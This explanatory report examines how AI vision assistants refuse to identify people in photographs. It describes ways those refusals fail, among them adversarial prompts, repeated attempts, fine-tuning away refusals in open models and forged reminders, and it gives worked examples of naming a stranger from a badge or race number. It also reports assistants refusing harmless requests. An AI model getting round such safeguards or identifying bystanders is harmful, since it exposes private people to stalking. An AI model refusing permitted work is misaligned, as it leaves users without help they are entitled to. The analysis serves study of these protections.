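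All the faces in that test belonged to people the patient already knew. A sighted passenger who looks at the woman on the train doesn't learn her name. Equal access would therefore let a blind person recognise friends, colleagues and public figures, but not justify naming every stranger in the carriage.

Software can be built to respect that limit. *A Web-Based Mobile App With a Smartwatch to Support Social Engagement* describes an aid for people with memory loss that recognises only people enrolled beforehand, up to 1,000 of them. Someone types in each person's name and relationship to the user and photographs their face from several angles. When the phone's camera later picks up that face, a smartwatch vibrates and shows the name. Enrolment works best when the person is willing to stand still for the pictures, so the system is awkward to use on strangers. Understanding AI proposes that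 the law make the same distinction between total strangers and people the user already knows.

GPT-4V's rules blocked this use as well. A blind user couldn't upload a portrait of her sister and ask whether the woman in a second photograph was the same person. OpenAI had reason to be careful, because a general chatbot can't easily tell a sister's portrait from one a stalker has copied from a website. An enrolment process like the memory aid's would reduce this risk, but OpenAI would have had to build it as a separate feature.

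Not all disability advocates accept accessibility as an argument for naming people. In *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought*, Aboulafia (2026) argues that Meta planned to use accessibility as a "Trojan horse" for face recognition in its glasses. She cites a company memo, reported by the *New York Times*, about introducing the feature first to attendees of a conference for the blind. She distinguishes tools that help blind people recognise faces or read expressions from a system that could identify anyone with a public account, and points out that disabled people are more likely than others to experience stalking and partner violence. She is criticising Meta and not Be My Eyes, whose users were asking for much less, but her argument is a good reason to ask whether any such feature does more than blind people need.

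A common technical suggestion is to give users more control. The review *Advancements in Smart Wearable Mobility Aids for Visual Impairments* recommends processing images on the device and letting the wearer switch face recognition on or off. Local processing would keep bystanders' faces off a company's servers, but the switch would not protect bystanders because the wearer controls it.

### Describing a face without naming it

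As a compromise, OpenAI let the Be My Eyes app describe people's faces and features without naming them. OpenAI justified this by the benefit to blind and low-vision users, and said it hoped "someday" to let those users identify people as sighted people do. This gave the app more freedom than ChatGPT, which was supposed to refuse questions about age and race. The system card still lists as an open question whether visually impaired people should receive special consideration.

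For *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 visually impaired users of Be My AI and collected examples of its output, some of which users had posted online between the launch and March 2024. The app described people in quite some detail, including their gender, approximate age, hair and ethnicity. One participant was pleased to learn that a friend in a picture was East Asian, because a blind person doesn't always have access to such information.

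Eight of the 14 participants had received descriptions that were inaccurate or insensitive, mostly about gender and age. The app mistook a woman with a hidden ponytail for someone with cropped hair and got her gender wrong. It called another woman old because her hair was grey, and the participant who reported this would have preferred to hear only about the grey hair. It described a woman with short hair as a "person", without stating a gender. OpenAI had worried about these kinds of mistakes in July 2023, but the users still valued the descriptions. They wanted more careful wording, which seems better than withholding descriptions.

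Descriptions can also hurt the person who asks for them. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* reports that one man felt insecure after a model's description of his hair colour and expression didn't match his own idea of them. Psychologists worry that judgements about beauty could contribute to anxiety and depression, particularly in people who can't check them by looking. A blind user can reasonably accept this risk to herself, but strangers don't get to choose whether the app reveals their names.

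Redmond says that the app once gave him a person's name without his asking, and concludes that it does recognise faces, whatever its purpose. He doesn't say whether the name was correct or whether the app could have got it from something else in the picture, so this is only weak evidence that the app recognised the face. It does suggest that a rule against answering "who is this?" is not enough if the model can name people in ordinary descriptions without being asked.

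There is little sign that the compromise has since been extended to naming people. Xie and colleagues don't include names in their list of details about people, although their examples come from the Be My Eyes app's first months. GPT-4o's "Unknown" answers in the *MMPB* benchmark are consistent with this, but they came from the general model, not the app, so they don't rule out a later exception for blind users.

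### Famous and dead people

A separate objection is that the refusal covers people who hardly need protection. The system card includes the question of whether models should identify "public figures such as Alan Turing" from their images. Turing, the British mathematician, died in 1954, so identifying him cannot help anyone stalk him, and books about the history of computing already print his portrait with his name. Of OpenAI's reasons for refusing, only the risk of a wrong answer has much force in his case.

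The refusal also means that a student with an uncaptioned photograph can't use GPT-4V to find out who is in it, and a blind newspaper reader doesn't get the name of a politician whom sighted readers recognise at once. The argument from equality is strongest for the blind reader, because strangers commonly recognise public figures' faces.

The usual reply is that somebody would have to decide who is public. *Person identification evaluations*, the forum thread where users argued over this, also includes ChatGPT's suggestions to give the decision to a committee or ethics board, ask the public for its views, and review the criteria regularly because prominence changes. These suggestions cover who might decide, but don't explain how they should do it. Having a Wikipedia page would be a simple test, but some people have one because of a single event they never wanted to be part of.

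Google's celebrity recognition tool let well-known people opt out, and in July 2023 OpenAI was considering the same approach. An opt-out suits an actor whose agent can handle it, but it would be much less useful to the man who slipped on the ice in a viral video, who may not know that the tool exists or that it can recognize his face.

Even with a perfect definition of a public figure, a model like GPT-4V would have to work out who is in a picture before it could apply an exception for famous people, and it could get that wrong. If it mistakes a private man for a minor politician, it will treat him as a public figure and give him the politician's name. A dedicated celebrity recogniser can make the same mistake, but its operators can limit its gallery to approved people and set a match threshold to screen out weak resemblances. GPT-4V had neither safeguard when it worked from its training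 alone. Refusing to identify anyone avoided the problem, but it also meant that GPT-4V would not name famous people such as Turing.

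## How assistants are made to refuse

A company that runs a vision assistant can try to keep it from identifying a stranger in a user's photograph by hiding the face before the model receives the picture, training the model to decline, or giving it written instructions to decline. The company can also check the answer before showing it to the user, and forbid other companies to build face recognition on its model. These measures fail in different ways, so a company has good reason to use several at once.

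### Hiding the face before the model receives it

In face redaction, software detects each face in an image and blurs or masks it before the model receives the image. The model then has no face to connect with a name. An adversarial prompt (a request worded to get an answer the assistant is meant to refuse) can't restore the face.

In July 2023, Microsoft blurred faces in photographs that users uploaded to its Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, according to ID Tech Wire. OpenAI also blurred faces in the Be My Eyes app that summer. The Decoder reported that the app still described the surroundings but no longer described the people.

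Blurring a face removes the expression and the direction of the gaze along with the identity. This is a serious drawback, because most questions about people in pictures can be answered without naming anyone. A simple detector will also blur the portrait on a banknote.

Redaction fails when the detector misses a face, and it leaves the rest of the picture intact. The tests by Bao and colleagues with replaced faces showed that a model can name a famous person from the scene alone. If the face of the woman on the train were blurred, the photograph could still show her name badge.

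Image files can also carry hidden metadata, such as where a phone took the picture or the names that someone added in a photo library. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who send images to its assistant Claude, states that Claude doesn't receive this metadata. Removing it prevents an assistant from using it to identify someone and leaves the picture itself unchanged.

Claude's software also shrinks large images, to limit computing costs rather than to protect anyone. It reduces a photograph 3,840 pixels wide to 1,456 pixels for older models and 2,576 for newer ones, so a face 200 pixels wide shrinks to about 76 or 134 pixels. The larger size exceeds the 112 pixels that many face-recognition networks use, and a user can avoid most of the shrinking by cropping the picture to the face first.

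### Training the model to decline

If the face reaches the model, the next protection is post-training, which is further training after the model has learned from its main collection of text and images. Developers show the model requests with the answers they want. They may also have people rate its answers and then adjust it to produce more of the kind people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI used this method for GPT-4V.

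OpenAI describes GPT-4V's refusal training in detail for two kinds of request, but not for identity requests. For illicit requests, OpenAI took harmful text questions, had GPT-4 pick the two most harmful phrases in each, and replaced those phrases with pictures from the web. A picture of a knife, for example, might stand for the word "kill". People then removed the poor examples.

For ungrounded inferences, OpenAI used examples from red teaming, in which testers try to get bad answers out of a model. One example pairs a person's photograph with a question about their personality type, and OpenAI wanted the model to answer, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." OpenAI also graded the style of these refusals, counting only short ones as correct. The share with the correct style rose from 7.5% to 50%. Brevity probably matters for identity requests too, because a long refusal can include enough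 description to identify the person.

The GPT-4V system card lists requests to identify people among those the model refuses and reports how often it refused them, but doesn't describe the training examples. OpenAI may have used similar examples or some other method.

The record is clearer for two later models, o3 and o4-mini. In their April system card, OpenAI (2025) states that it post-trained its reasoning models to refuse requests to identify a person from an image. Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before answering, and OpenAI trained these two to work through its safety policies in those steps. This might help them handle requests unlike any in their training examples. However, the models could also crop an image or search the web while reasoning, which gave them more ways to find a name. OpenAI has since taken both models out of production.

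Trained refusals have the advantage of applying in every product that uses the model. If a developer puts the model in a dating app and writes no instructions about faces, the model should still decline to name a woman whom a user photographed on a train.

Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. The best figures come from a similar case, voice recognition. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains that the model was trained not to identify a speaker by voice, but to give the name if the recording itself contained it. The model was also allowed to attribute famous quotations, so it should answer "Abraham Lincoln" if a stranger recites "four score and seven years ago". Training raised the share of correct refusals from 83% to 98%. The share of permitted questions handled correctly also rose, from 70% to 83%, but this still left about one in six wrong. An assistant with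 the same error rate for images would often refuse to read out a name printed under a photograph.

Refusal training doesn't remove what the model has learned, as Ma and colleagues showed in their unlearning experiments. The model may still give a name if a request differs enough from the examples used in refusal training.

OpenAI reports filtering the training data for GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini to remove some personal information, but it doesn't explain whether the filters remove captioned portraits of private people. Removing those portraits would be a stronger protection than refusal, because a model can't reveal a name it hasn't learned.

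### Instructing the assistant in writing

A company can also put instructions in a system prompt, which is text the model receives before the user's message. The company can change this text without retraining the model, so it can correct a problem quickly.

In an unusually explicit instruction of July 2024, Anthropic told Claude to respond "as if it is completely face blind" and never to name a person in an image from the face or imply that it recognised anyone. If the user supplied a name, Claude could discuss the person with that name, but not confirm that this was the person in the picture. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted the instruction on his blog.

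Suppose the passenger guesses that the woman is a dentist whose name he has seen on a sign. Under this instruction, Claude could tell him what it had learned about the dentist, but not whether the face was hers. But someone describing a picture of her own sister could use her sister's name throughout the conversation, so the instruction would limit her very little.

The words "as if" leave open whether the model lacks the ability. Willison wondered whether Claude might be more capable with faces when developers used it without Anthropic's chat prompt. He had not tested this, but the suspicion is sensible because a system prompt only affects the products that include it. Such an instruction can also mislead users, since someone told that the assistant can't recognise faces may believe it and underestimate what the same model could do without the instruction.

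By November 2026, the prompt that Anthropic publishes for one of its main models no longer included the face-blind instruction. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), in its 9 November version, tells Claude to decline only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". Read literally, that would let Claude name Alan Turing from a photograph. But Anthropic still tells developers that Claude refuses to name people in images, so the refusal presumably comes from something other than this prompt.

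The refusals most likely come from training. They could also come from an "image_reminder", one of six reminders and warnings that Anthropic may add to a conversation when a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories, such as allowed and suspicious) detects something or another condition is met. Anthropic lists this reminder without its wording, so it may not concern faces. *Model Card Claude 3* describes an earlier use of the method, in which automated systems flagged requests that broke Anthropic's usage policy and triggered an instruction to respond more cautiously.

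The instruction may also remain in a part of the prompt that Anthropic doesn't publish. When Willison asked Claude about a rule missing from a published prompt, Claude's answer was that the rule came from extra blocks of text for features such as memory and web search. Willison concluded that important parts of the prompt remain unpublished. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one is a good reason not to treat the missing sentence as proof that Anthropic changed its policy.

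Written instructions can also conflict with one another. Developers who use OpenAI's models add their own message to each conversation, and OpenAI recognised that they could use this message to get around the model's safeguards. OpenAI therefore trained o3 and o4-mini to prioritise system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. In tests where a system message conflicted with a developer message, o3 followed the system message 86% of the time and o4-mini 68%. When the system message conflicted with a user message, the figures were 79% and 75%.

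Those tests weren't about faces, and OpenAI designed some of them to be difficult. In one, the system message instructed the model to act as a maths tutor and not give away the solution, while the user tried to trick it into doing so. The smaller model withheld the solution in only 69% of attempts. A written instruction alone would probably be too weak to stop a model from naming people.

Users can also forge instructions from Anthropic, because its real reminders can arrive at the end of the user's own message. The Opus 5 prompt therefore tells Claude to be careful with text in that position and states that Anthropic never sends reminders that loosen Claude's restrictions.

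### Checking the request and the answer

A company can also run separate software that checks the conversation. With GPT-4V, OpenAI used its existing moderation classifiers on the text that users sent and the model produced. To catch users who hide a forbidden question in a picture, such as a photograph of the words "How do I build a bomb?", software also reads any text in the image and scores it for harmful content.

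This check would do little to protect the woman on the train. "Who is this?" is a harmless question about a picture of a statue, and a photograph of a woman on a train is harmless by itself. OpenAI recognised the general problem that text and image can each be harmless while the combination is not. A useful check for identification has to consider both together, or check the answer for a name.

OpenAI built a check of the second type for voices. GPT-4o was supposed to speak only in a few approved voices, but in rare cases during testing it imitated the user's. A separate classifier checks the speech as the model generates it and cuts it off if the voice is wrong. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and about 96% of its interruptions in English were justified.

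A similar check for photographs could block any personal name that didn't appear in the user's message or in readable text in the picture. It would catch a name even when the user had persuaded the model to ignore its training. The GPT-4V card doesn't describe such a check, and it would be harder to build than the one for voices. The voice check only has to recognize a few approved voices, but a name check would have to distinguish the name of someone in the picture from a name that might belong to a painter, a shop or a street.

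The model could also identify the woman without naming her. If it described her as "the head teacher of the primary school in this village", the passenger could find her name on the school's website. A company that checks conversations only after they end may close the passenger's account, but he will already have the woman's name.

### Rules for developers

Many people use these models through products that other companies build. These products send images to the model and receive answers through an interface called an API. The model's maker doesn't control the rest of the product, so it relies partly on rules about what developers may build.

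Anthropic's guide holds developers to its ban on naming people and refers them to the company's usage policy. It states no exception for uses such as an app that helps people with memory loss. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Privacy and Identity Compromise*, an outside summary of that policy, describes a ban on collecting people's private data without permission and on accessing biometric information unlawfully. The word "unlawfully" could allow some biometric uses, so the guide's unqualified ban on naming is stricter.

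Usage rules work best against a company that openly sells an app for naming strangers, because the assistant's maker can find the app and cut off its access. They work less well against one person with a private script. A developer can also have a specialised face network identify the person and use the assistant only to write up the result.

Anthropic's sentence about naming doesn't settle whether Claude should refuse to match faces without naming anyone. Claude's API accepts up to 600 images in one request for most models, so a developer could send a snapshot with several hundred numbered portraits and ask which one shows the person in the snapshot, while keeping the list of names on his own computer. OpenAI's rule for GPT-4V was clearer because it expressly covered comparisons.

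### How the companies' rules compare

OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon have published statements that their models refuse to identify people in images, but the statements differ in detail. AWS's *Image understanding limitations* states that Amazon's Nova models do not identify or name individuals "in images, documents or videos". For documents, this presumably applies only to people pictured in them, since a model that couldn't repeat a name written in a letter would be impractical for office work.

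Anthropic's wording has become slightly narrower. In a version of its guide from the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a late-2025 model, Anthropic wrote that Claude could not "identify (i.e., name)" people. The autumn 2026 guide mentions only naming. The change may be only editorial, because the earlier version already defined identifying as naming.

OpenAI's general principles don't fill the gaps in its system cards. The 27 October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* commits the company to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI". That phrase fits ChatGPT's users better than strangers in their photographs, and it doesn't make clear whether ChatGPT may name a senator.

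| Rule | Public figures | A name the user supplies | Comparing two faces | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4V (September 2023) | No exception | No exception stated | Refuses | Be My Eyes could describe faces but not name them |
| Anthropic, chat instruction (July 2024) | No exception | May discuss the named person without confirming a match | Not mentioned, but Claude must not imply it can identify by face | Applies where the chat prompt is in use |
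| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | No exception stated | Not stated | Not stated | Model should rank system messages above developers' |
| Anthropic, developer guide (autumn 2026) | No exception stated | Not stated | Not stated | No exception stated |
| Amazon, Nova (undated) | No exception stated | Not stated | Not stated | No exception stated |

The column about supplied names has the most important gaps. Reading a name from a caption isn't face recognition, and refusing to do it doesn't protect the person, whose name is already in the picture. OpenAI drew this distinction for voices in 2024, when it let GPT-4o use a name spoken in a recording. With a similar statement about captions and name badges, users and developers would know what to expect. The statement would also have to cover false captions, since a user can type any name under any face.

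### Models that anyone can download

Most of these protections depend on the company that runs the model. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and decide whether to blur faces, which instructions to include and whether any software checks the answers. The maker doesn't see conversations on these copies, so it can't notice misuse or close an account. It can forbid face recognition in the licence, but enforcing that against an unknown person with a private copy is hardly practical.

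An open model's weights include the effects of its refusal training, but whoever runs the model can undo them. One way is to train the model a little further on examples in which it answers questions about identity, which is the same method that taught it to refuse, but with the opposite answers. If the names are still in the model, this training only has to get the model to output them. Some open models may not need this, since Kimi-K3 named famous people without further training when Bao and colleagues tested it.

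Removing a model's refusal doesn't enable it to recognise any new faces. A modified copy might be able to name a senator but not a stranger on a train. It would compare the stranger's photograph with a named portrait if asked, but specialised face networks did this far better in tests by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel. Someone who can remove a refusal could probably also set up one of those networks. For now, the refusal in an open model mainly affects people who don't modify it, and removing it adds fairly little to what a determined person can already do. That would change if general models became as good as specialised networks at comparing strangers' faces.

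Information that the maker leaves out of the training data is harder for others to restore. If the maker replaces names in captions with words such as "actor", as the makers of one collection used by Hintersdorf and colleagues did, a downloaded model can reveal far fewer names. However, the model also learns to identify fewer public figures. Anyone with captioned photographs can still add people later, as Ma and colleagues did with invented people.

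## How well the refusals hold

If a model has learned to connect names with faces, users get those names only when a refusal fails. OpenAI has published direct measurements of how often refusals fail, although several of its later system cards leave them out. Outside researchers have studied related failures, including refusals of harmless requests.

### Tests of identity requests

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4V refused more than 98% of identity requests and was right 0% of the time when it had to pick the answer from five options.

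The accuracy of 0% doesn't show that the model was unable to recognise anyone. Suppose both figures come from the same requests, and the model refused 98% of them and guessed on the rest. One guess in five would be right, so accuracy would be 0.4%, which rounds to zero. Even if every answer it gave were correct, accuracy would be only 2%. The 0% figure therefore suggests that the few answers the model gave were mostly wrong.

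In November 2023, outside researchers reported that they had got GPT-4V to name celebrities.

The April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini separates ordinary requests from adversarial prompts. OpenAI compared the two models with an earlier reasoning model, o1, in a version newer than the one it launched. The scores run from 0 to 1. OpenAI doesn't define them for identity requests, but they are presumably the share of requests the model correctly refused.

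| Test | o1 | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a person, ordinary requests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identifying a person, adversarial prompts | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Ungrounded inference, ordinary requests | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Ungrounded inference, adversarial prompts | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Adversarial prompts from human testers, other harmful content | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models scored at or near the maximum on ordinary requests. They differed more on the adversarial prompts, where o1 failed on nearly a quarter. It did far better on the prompts in the last row, which people had written to get other kinds of forbidden content. So a model that is hard to trick in general can still be fairly easy to trick into identifying faces, although the identity prompts may simply have been more difficult.

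In a separate exercise, outside testers held conversations with several anonymous models at once, using images as well as text, and judged which answer was the least safe. Here too, they generally rated the newer models safer, with o3 and o4-mini ahead of o1, and all three ahead of GPT-4o. The testers looked for any kind of unsafe answer, so the ratings are only weak evidence of how the models handle faces.

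OpenAI doesn't report how many identity requests it used, and this matters most for the perfect scores. If a model refuses 30 out of 30 requests, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%, because a model that failed that often would have about a 5% chance of passing all 30. With 300 requests and no failures, the upper limit falls to about 1%. Some of OpenAI's tests are small, and it explains in the same card that o4-mini's score of 0.93 on extremist content came from 28 correct refusals out of 30.

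The size of the test also affects the comparison between models. If OpenAI had used 100 adversarial prompts, o3 would have failed on 5 and o4-mini on 12, and that gap could be due to chance. The company doesn't describe the prompts either, so they could resemble what an ordinary user would type or be the work of specialists.

### When the user tries again

A score of 0.95 sounds reassuring, but a user who gets a refusal can ask again. If each attempt is independent of the others and the model refuses with probability *r*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is

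$$1 - r^n$$

For o3 on adversarial prompts, *r* is 0.95, so the chance that at least one of fourteen attempts gets past the refusal is 1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>, or about 51%. The chance passes 50% on the sixth attempt for o4-mini and on the third for o1.

| Attempts | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12% | 23% |
| 5 | 23% | 47% | 73% |
| 14 | 51% | 83% | 97% |

Real attempts are not independent. Suppose a test has 100 adversarial prompts, of which five always work and the other 95 never do, so the model scores 0.95. Someone who picks one prompt at random and repeats it fourteen times has a 5% chance of success, because a prompt that fails once will always fail. Someone who tries fourteen different prompts has a chance of about 54%. Anyone who finds a working prompt can use it on every photograph they take and post it online for other people, who will then be refused much less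 often than the score of 0.95 suggests.

People also learn from a refusal and change their next request, which should make later attempts more likely to succeed. Within a single conversation, the model receives its earlier refusals along with each new message. This might make it refuse again, or a persistent user might gradually get it to comply. The company can also close the account of someone who keeps trying. Because some of these effects make success more likely and others less, the 51% illustrates why a high score per attempt can mislead, but it shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

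Refusals of other kinds of harmful request still seem to be weakest in long conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that Microsoft's red team found the main reasoning model highly resistant to generic attacks made in a single message. Attacks tailored to the model over several messages occasionally succeeded, but they took a lot of effort. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a later test with simulated attackers who adapt and escalate during a conversation, and reports the model's worst-case success in resisting them at different levels of attacker effort. Those attackers sought harmful assistance in general, and a similar test for requests to identify people would be much more informative than a score per prompt.

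### Whether the name is right

When a refusal fails, the answer may still be wrong. The chance that a user learns someone's real name from a face is roughly the chance that the refusal fails multiplied by the chance that the model can identify the face. For illustration, if a model could identify one private person in a hundred and its refusals failed 5% of the time, one attempt would produce the right name about once in 2,000 cases. Fourteen independent attempts would raise this to about one in 200. Asking again can overcome a refusal, but it doesn't help if the model can't identify the face. For a senator whom the model can certainly identify, the chance after fourteen attempts would be 51%, which is the chance that at least one refusal fails.

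These scores matter most for public figures and for semi-private people whose captioned photographs were in the training data. They matter less for the woman on the train, at least when the assistant works from her face alone. The exception is a request to compare her with a named portrait, where a model that guesses yes or no will be right about half the time.

The GPT-4V test used OpenAI employees as stand-ins for private people, and refusing to name them was mostly easy because the model couldn't recognize their faces. It's unclear what the test counted as a refusal. "I don't know who this is" protects the person just as well as "I can't help with that", but it may only mean that the model can't recognize the face, whereas "I can't help with that" is the result of training. If a model has learned to give only the first response, a later version that recognizes more faces could start naming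 people. Testing with private people outside the company would help, but it would raise the privacy problem that led other researchers to use celebrities and invented people.

OpenAI's 2025 scores don't measure how often the models were right when they did name someone. Results from another test, PersonQA, suggest that many of those names could be wrong. PersonQA asks text questions on publicly known facts about people. The model that was hardest to trick into identifying a person, o3, answered 59% correctly and gave false answers to 33% without web access, OpenAI reported. Under the same condition, o1 gave false answers to 16%. OpenAI's explanation is that o3 makes more claims overall, so it gets more right and more wrong.

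Web access largely removes these errors. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), o3 with a browser answered 96.6% of PersonQA questions correctly and 2.4% falsely. PersonQA starts from a name and doesn't involve faces, so these figures can't be applied directly to facial recognition. But they suggest that a correct identification is more useful to a stalker when the assistant can search the web, because most of what it then says about the person is true.

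### The test disappears from later cards

In July 2025, three months after the o3 card, OpenAI introduced new image tests with ChatGPT agent, a version of its assistant that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The tests cover hate, extremism, illicit behaviour, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content, but not identifying people. OpenAI used the same tests for GPT-5 that August. The cards for GPT-5.5 Instant, from May 2026, and GPT-5.6, from July, report on only four of the six categories. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), three models score between 0.966 and 0.999 on these four, but the scores don't measure how the models handle a photograph of a stranger.

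OpenAI doesn't explain in these cards why the identity test results are missing. It may still run the test internally, and the omission doesn't mean that it has relaxed its rule.

One possible explanation is that the test had become too easy. The company gave this reason in July 2025 when it announced that it would soon stop publishing an older set of text tests, on which its recent models scored almost perfectly. The explanation would fit the ordinary identity requests, where three models in a row had scored 1.00, but not the adversarial prompts, where the best score was 0.95 and left room for improvement.

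With GPT-5, OpenAI moved away from training models either to help fully or to refuse, and toward training them to give the most helpful answer that stays within its rules, which it calls a safe completion. Asked to name a woman photographed on a train, a model trained this way might describe her coat and the book she is reading but leave out her name. That answer follows the rule, but a test that counts refusals would wrongly mark it as a failure. A better test would check whether each answer identifies the person. OpenAI's newer image tests do grade the content of answers, so adding a category for identity should not be very difficult.

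The closest thing to a replacement in these cards is a test of how ChatGPT agent handles privacy-invasive tasks online. The agent is not supposed to research or infer personal data that people strongly expect to remain private, and OpenAI reports that it correctly refused 98.5% of the tasks. This is arguably a more important test for a private individual than whether the model can identify her from her face. However, OpenAI doesn't describe the tasks, so it's unclear whether any of them started from a photograph.

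OpenAI also has a method that could show how often refusals fail in ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it took past ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this, had the new model write the last answer again, and used software to check the results for violations. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of the model's turns would break OpenAI's harassment policy. The estimate excludes conversations that combine text with other media, so it does not cover requests to identify someone in a photograph.

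### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused every request involving a person would get a perfect score on all of these tests but be nearly useless for family photographs. The benchmark *MMPB* roughly indicates how much ordinary use the refusals block. It introduced a person to each model with reference pictures or a written description, using a placeholder instead of a name, then asked whether this person appeared in a new picture or what the person was wearing. Other questions gave the model a written list of someone's likes and dislikes and asked, for example, which activity that person would enjoy.

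When the introduction used pictures, individual models evaded up to 2,237 of 7,501 questions about people, or nearly 30%. Every commercial model in the study except Google's Gemini evaded some questions about people, including those about preferences. One openly available model, InternVL2.5-78B, evaded questions only when they required recognising someone.

Commercial models were slightly better than open ones at recognising a user's pets and possessions but worse at recognising people. This contrast is the best evidence that safety training is responsible for their weaker recognition of people.

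| Average score before further conversation (%) | Open models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising animals | 69.2 | 73.4 |
| Recognising objects | 75.7 | 79.1 |
| Recognising people | 74.3 | 68.9 |
| Questions about people's preferences | 52.8 | 37.0 |

Models vary widely around these averages, and the count of evasive answers is rough. The researchers searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "Unknown". An honest "Unknown" about a blurry picture would count as evasive, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers often went uncounted because it described the picture instead of answering the question. Most of the people shown were characters in film portraits, and a model that recognised a famous actor may have been more cautious than it would be with a private individual.

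Whether these refusals are mistakes depends on whose standard is used. Under OpenAI's rule against comparing faces, a model should decline to say whether the person in the reference picture is also in the new one. But refusing to say which hobby would suit someone whose hobbies the user has just listed does not seem to protect anyone.

Models also refuse harmless requests that have nothing to do with identity. OpenAI's tests for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, included harmless requests that combined text with an image. GPT-4.5 answered 31% of them, GPT-4o 48% and o1 96%. On forbidden requests, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o responded acceptably 99% of the time and o1 96%. Developers tend to choose harmless test requests that look risky, so GPT-4o probably refused a smaller share of everyday questions about pictures. o1 also failed most often on adversarial identity prompts. This hints at a trade-off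 between refusing harmless requests and answering forbidden ones, though the identity tests covered different requests and may have used a different version of o1.

Stricter refusals can add little safety while blocking many more harmless requests. For image generation, OpenAI found that o3's refusals gave safe results for 98% of adversarial requests, compared with 96% for GPT-4o's, but the system fulfilled 55% of harmless requests with o3, compared with 86% with GPT-4o. The tradeoff could be quite different for requests to identify people.

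GPT-4V sometimes refused even when the question had nothing to do with a person's identity. In *SHIELD*, Shi, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked it and Gemini whether a face was real or a fake such as a mask or a printed photograph, a check that face-recognition systems need to make. In one example with two pictures of real faces, GPT-4V answered three versions of the question correctly and refused the other three. In another, where the people wore glasses, it refused four of six. Gemini answered every version in both examples but got half wrong. These are single examples from models that are several years old, and they don't give an overall refusal rate, but they show that a face alone could be enough to trigger a refusal.

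### Different answers to the same request

Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random from the likely options, so they can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. Similarly, doctors who tested GPT-4V before its launch found that it could answer the same question about a medical image correctly once and incorrectly another time.

*Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) measured how well refusals hold, though its main experiment tested image editing, not identification. The researchers asked one OpenAI image model and one Google model to edit 1,002 computer-generated faces so that each person looked Hispanic, Black, White or Asian, and either gay or straight. This gave eight requests per face, or 8,016 in all, and they tried each one up to five times in the same words.

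The OpenAI model often refused a request on one try and carried it out on another. It still refused about 24% of requests after five tries, so its refusal rate on a single try must have been higher. The Google model was more consistent, mainly because it rarely refused. After five tries, only five of the 8,016 requests made to it had produced no picture.

Refusals also varied with the group named in the request. The OpenAI model refused more often when the request contained the word "gay" than "straight", and more often for "Asian" and "Hispanic" than for "Black" or "White". All of these requests used the same faces, so the difference came from the words and doesn't show that an assistant would name people of one race more readily than another. The pictures also seem to matter, because with the same wording the model refused 30% of the requests for faces from one collection and 17% for faces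 from another. To find out whether refusals protect everyone equally, a company would have to ask "who is this?" about photographs of people from different groups and publish the results for each group. The identity scores that OpenAI published in 2025 are only overall figures.

In a smaller test, Datta and colleagues asked questions closer to those vision assistants receive. They showed the models a single face and asked whether the person was gay or straight, and both models consistently refused. When they showed two faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay, the refusal rate fell to 91% for the OpenAI model and 92% for the Google model. Both questions involve judging the same trait from a face, but a company that tested only the first would have missed the failures on the second.

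## How a person can be named without recognising the face

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service for businesses, offered a version of GPT-4 that accepted images, and blurred any faces before passing the images to the model. Microsoft still warned customers that the model could name some people. For example, it could identify a popular athlete from his team's shirt with his number on it.

### Clues in the rest of the picture

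If a private individual, such as a woman on a train, is wearing a name badge, an assistant can read her name from it the same way it reads a menu.

Other clues only narrow down who she could be. Suppose her name is hidden but her badge shows the logo of a hospital with 3,000 employees. If three-quarters of them are women, that leaves 2,250. If a fifth of those women are about forty, that leaves 450, and if one employee in 75 works in the pharmacy named on her lanyard, about six are left. This assumes the clues are independent, which is rarely quite true, but the passenger could still end up with a list short enough to check himself.

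A street sign or shopfront narrows the search by indicating where the photo was taken. A photo of someone unlocking her front door poses a greater risk, because her address can lead to her name.

The user can also add information that the picture lacks. If the passenger types that the woman got on at a certain village and was marking schoolbooks, he has described a village teacher, and an assistant could try to identify her without the photograph.

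### A runner's number

Suppose a spectator at a half marathon photographs a runner he has never met. The picture shows the number 2143 on her chest and a banner with the name of the race. The organisers publish a results page that lists each runner's number, name, club and finishing time. If the spectator asks an assistant with web search who she is, it can use the race name and her number to find her name on that page, even if her face is hidden in the photo.

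The published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon treat the steps differently.

| Step | Under the published rules |
|---|---|
| Read the number and the name of the race | Allowed, as ordinary reading of text |
| Find the results page | Allowed, as an ordinary web search |
| Find the name listed beside 2143 | Not covered by the rules on images |
| Tell the spectator that this is the woman's name | OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic's developer guide rule it out; Anthropic's 2024 chat instruction may have allowed it |
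| Look for her address | Not covered by the rules on images, though rules on personal data may apply |

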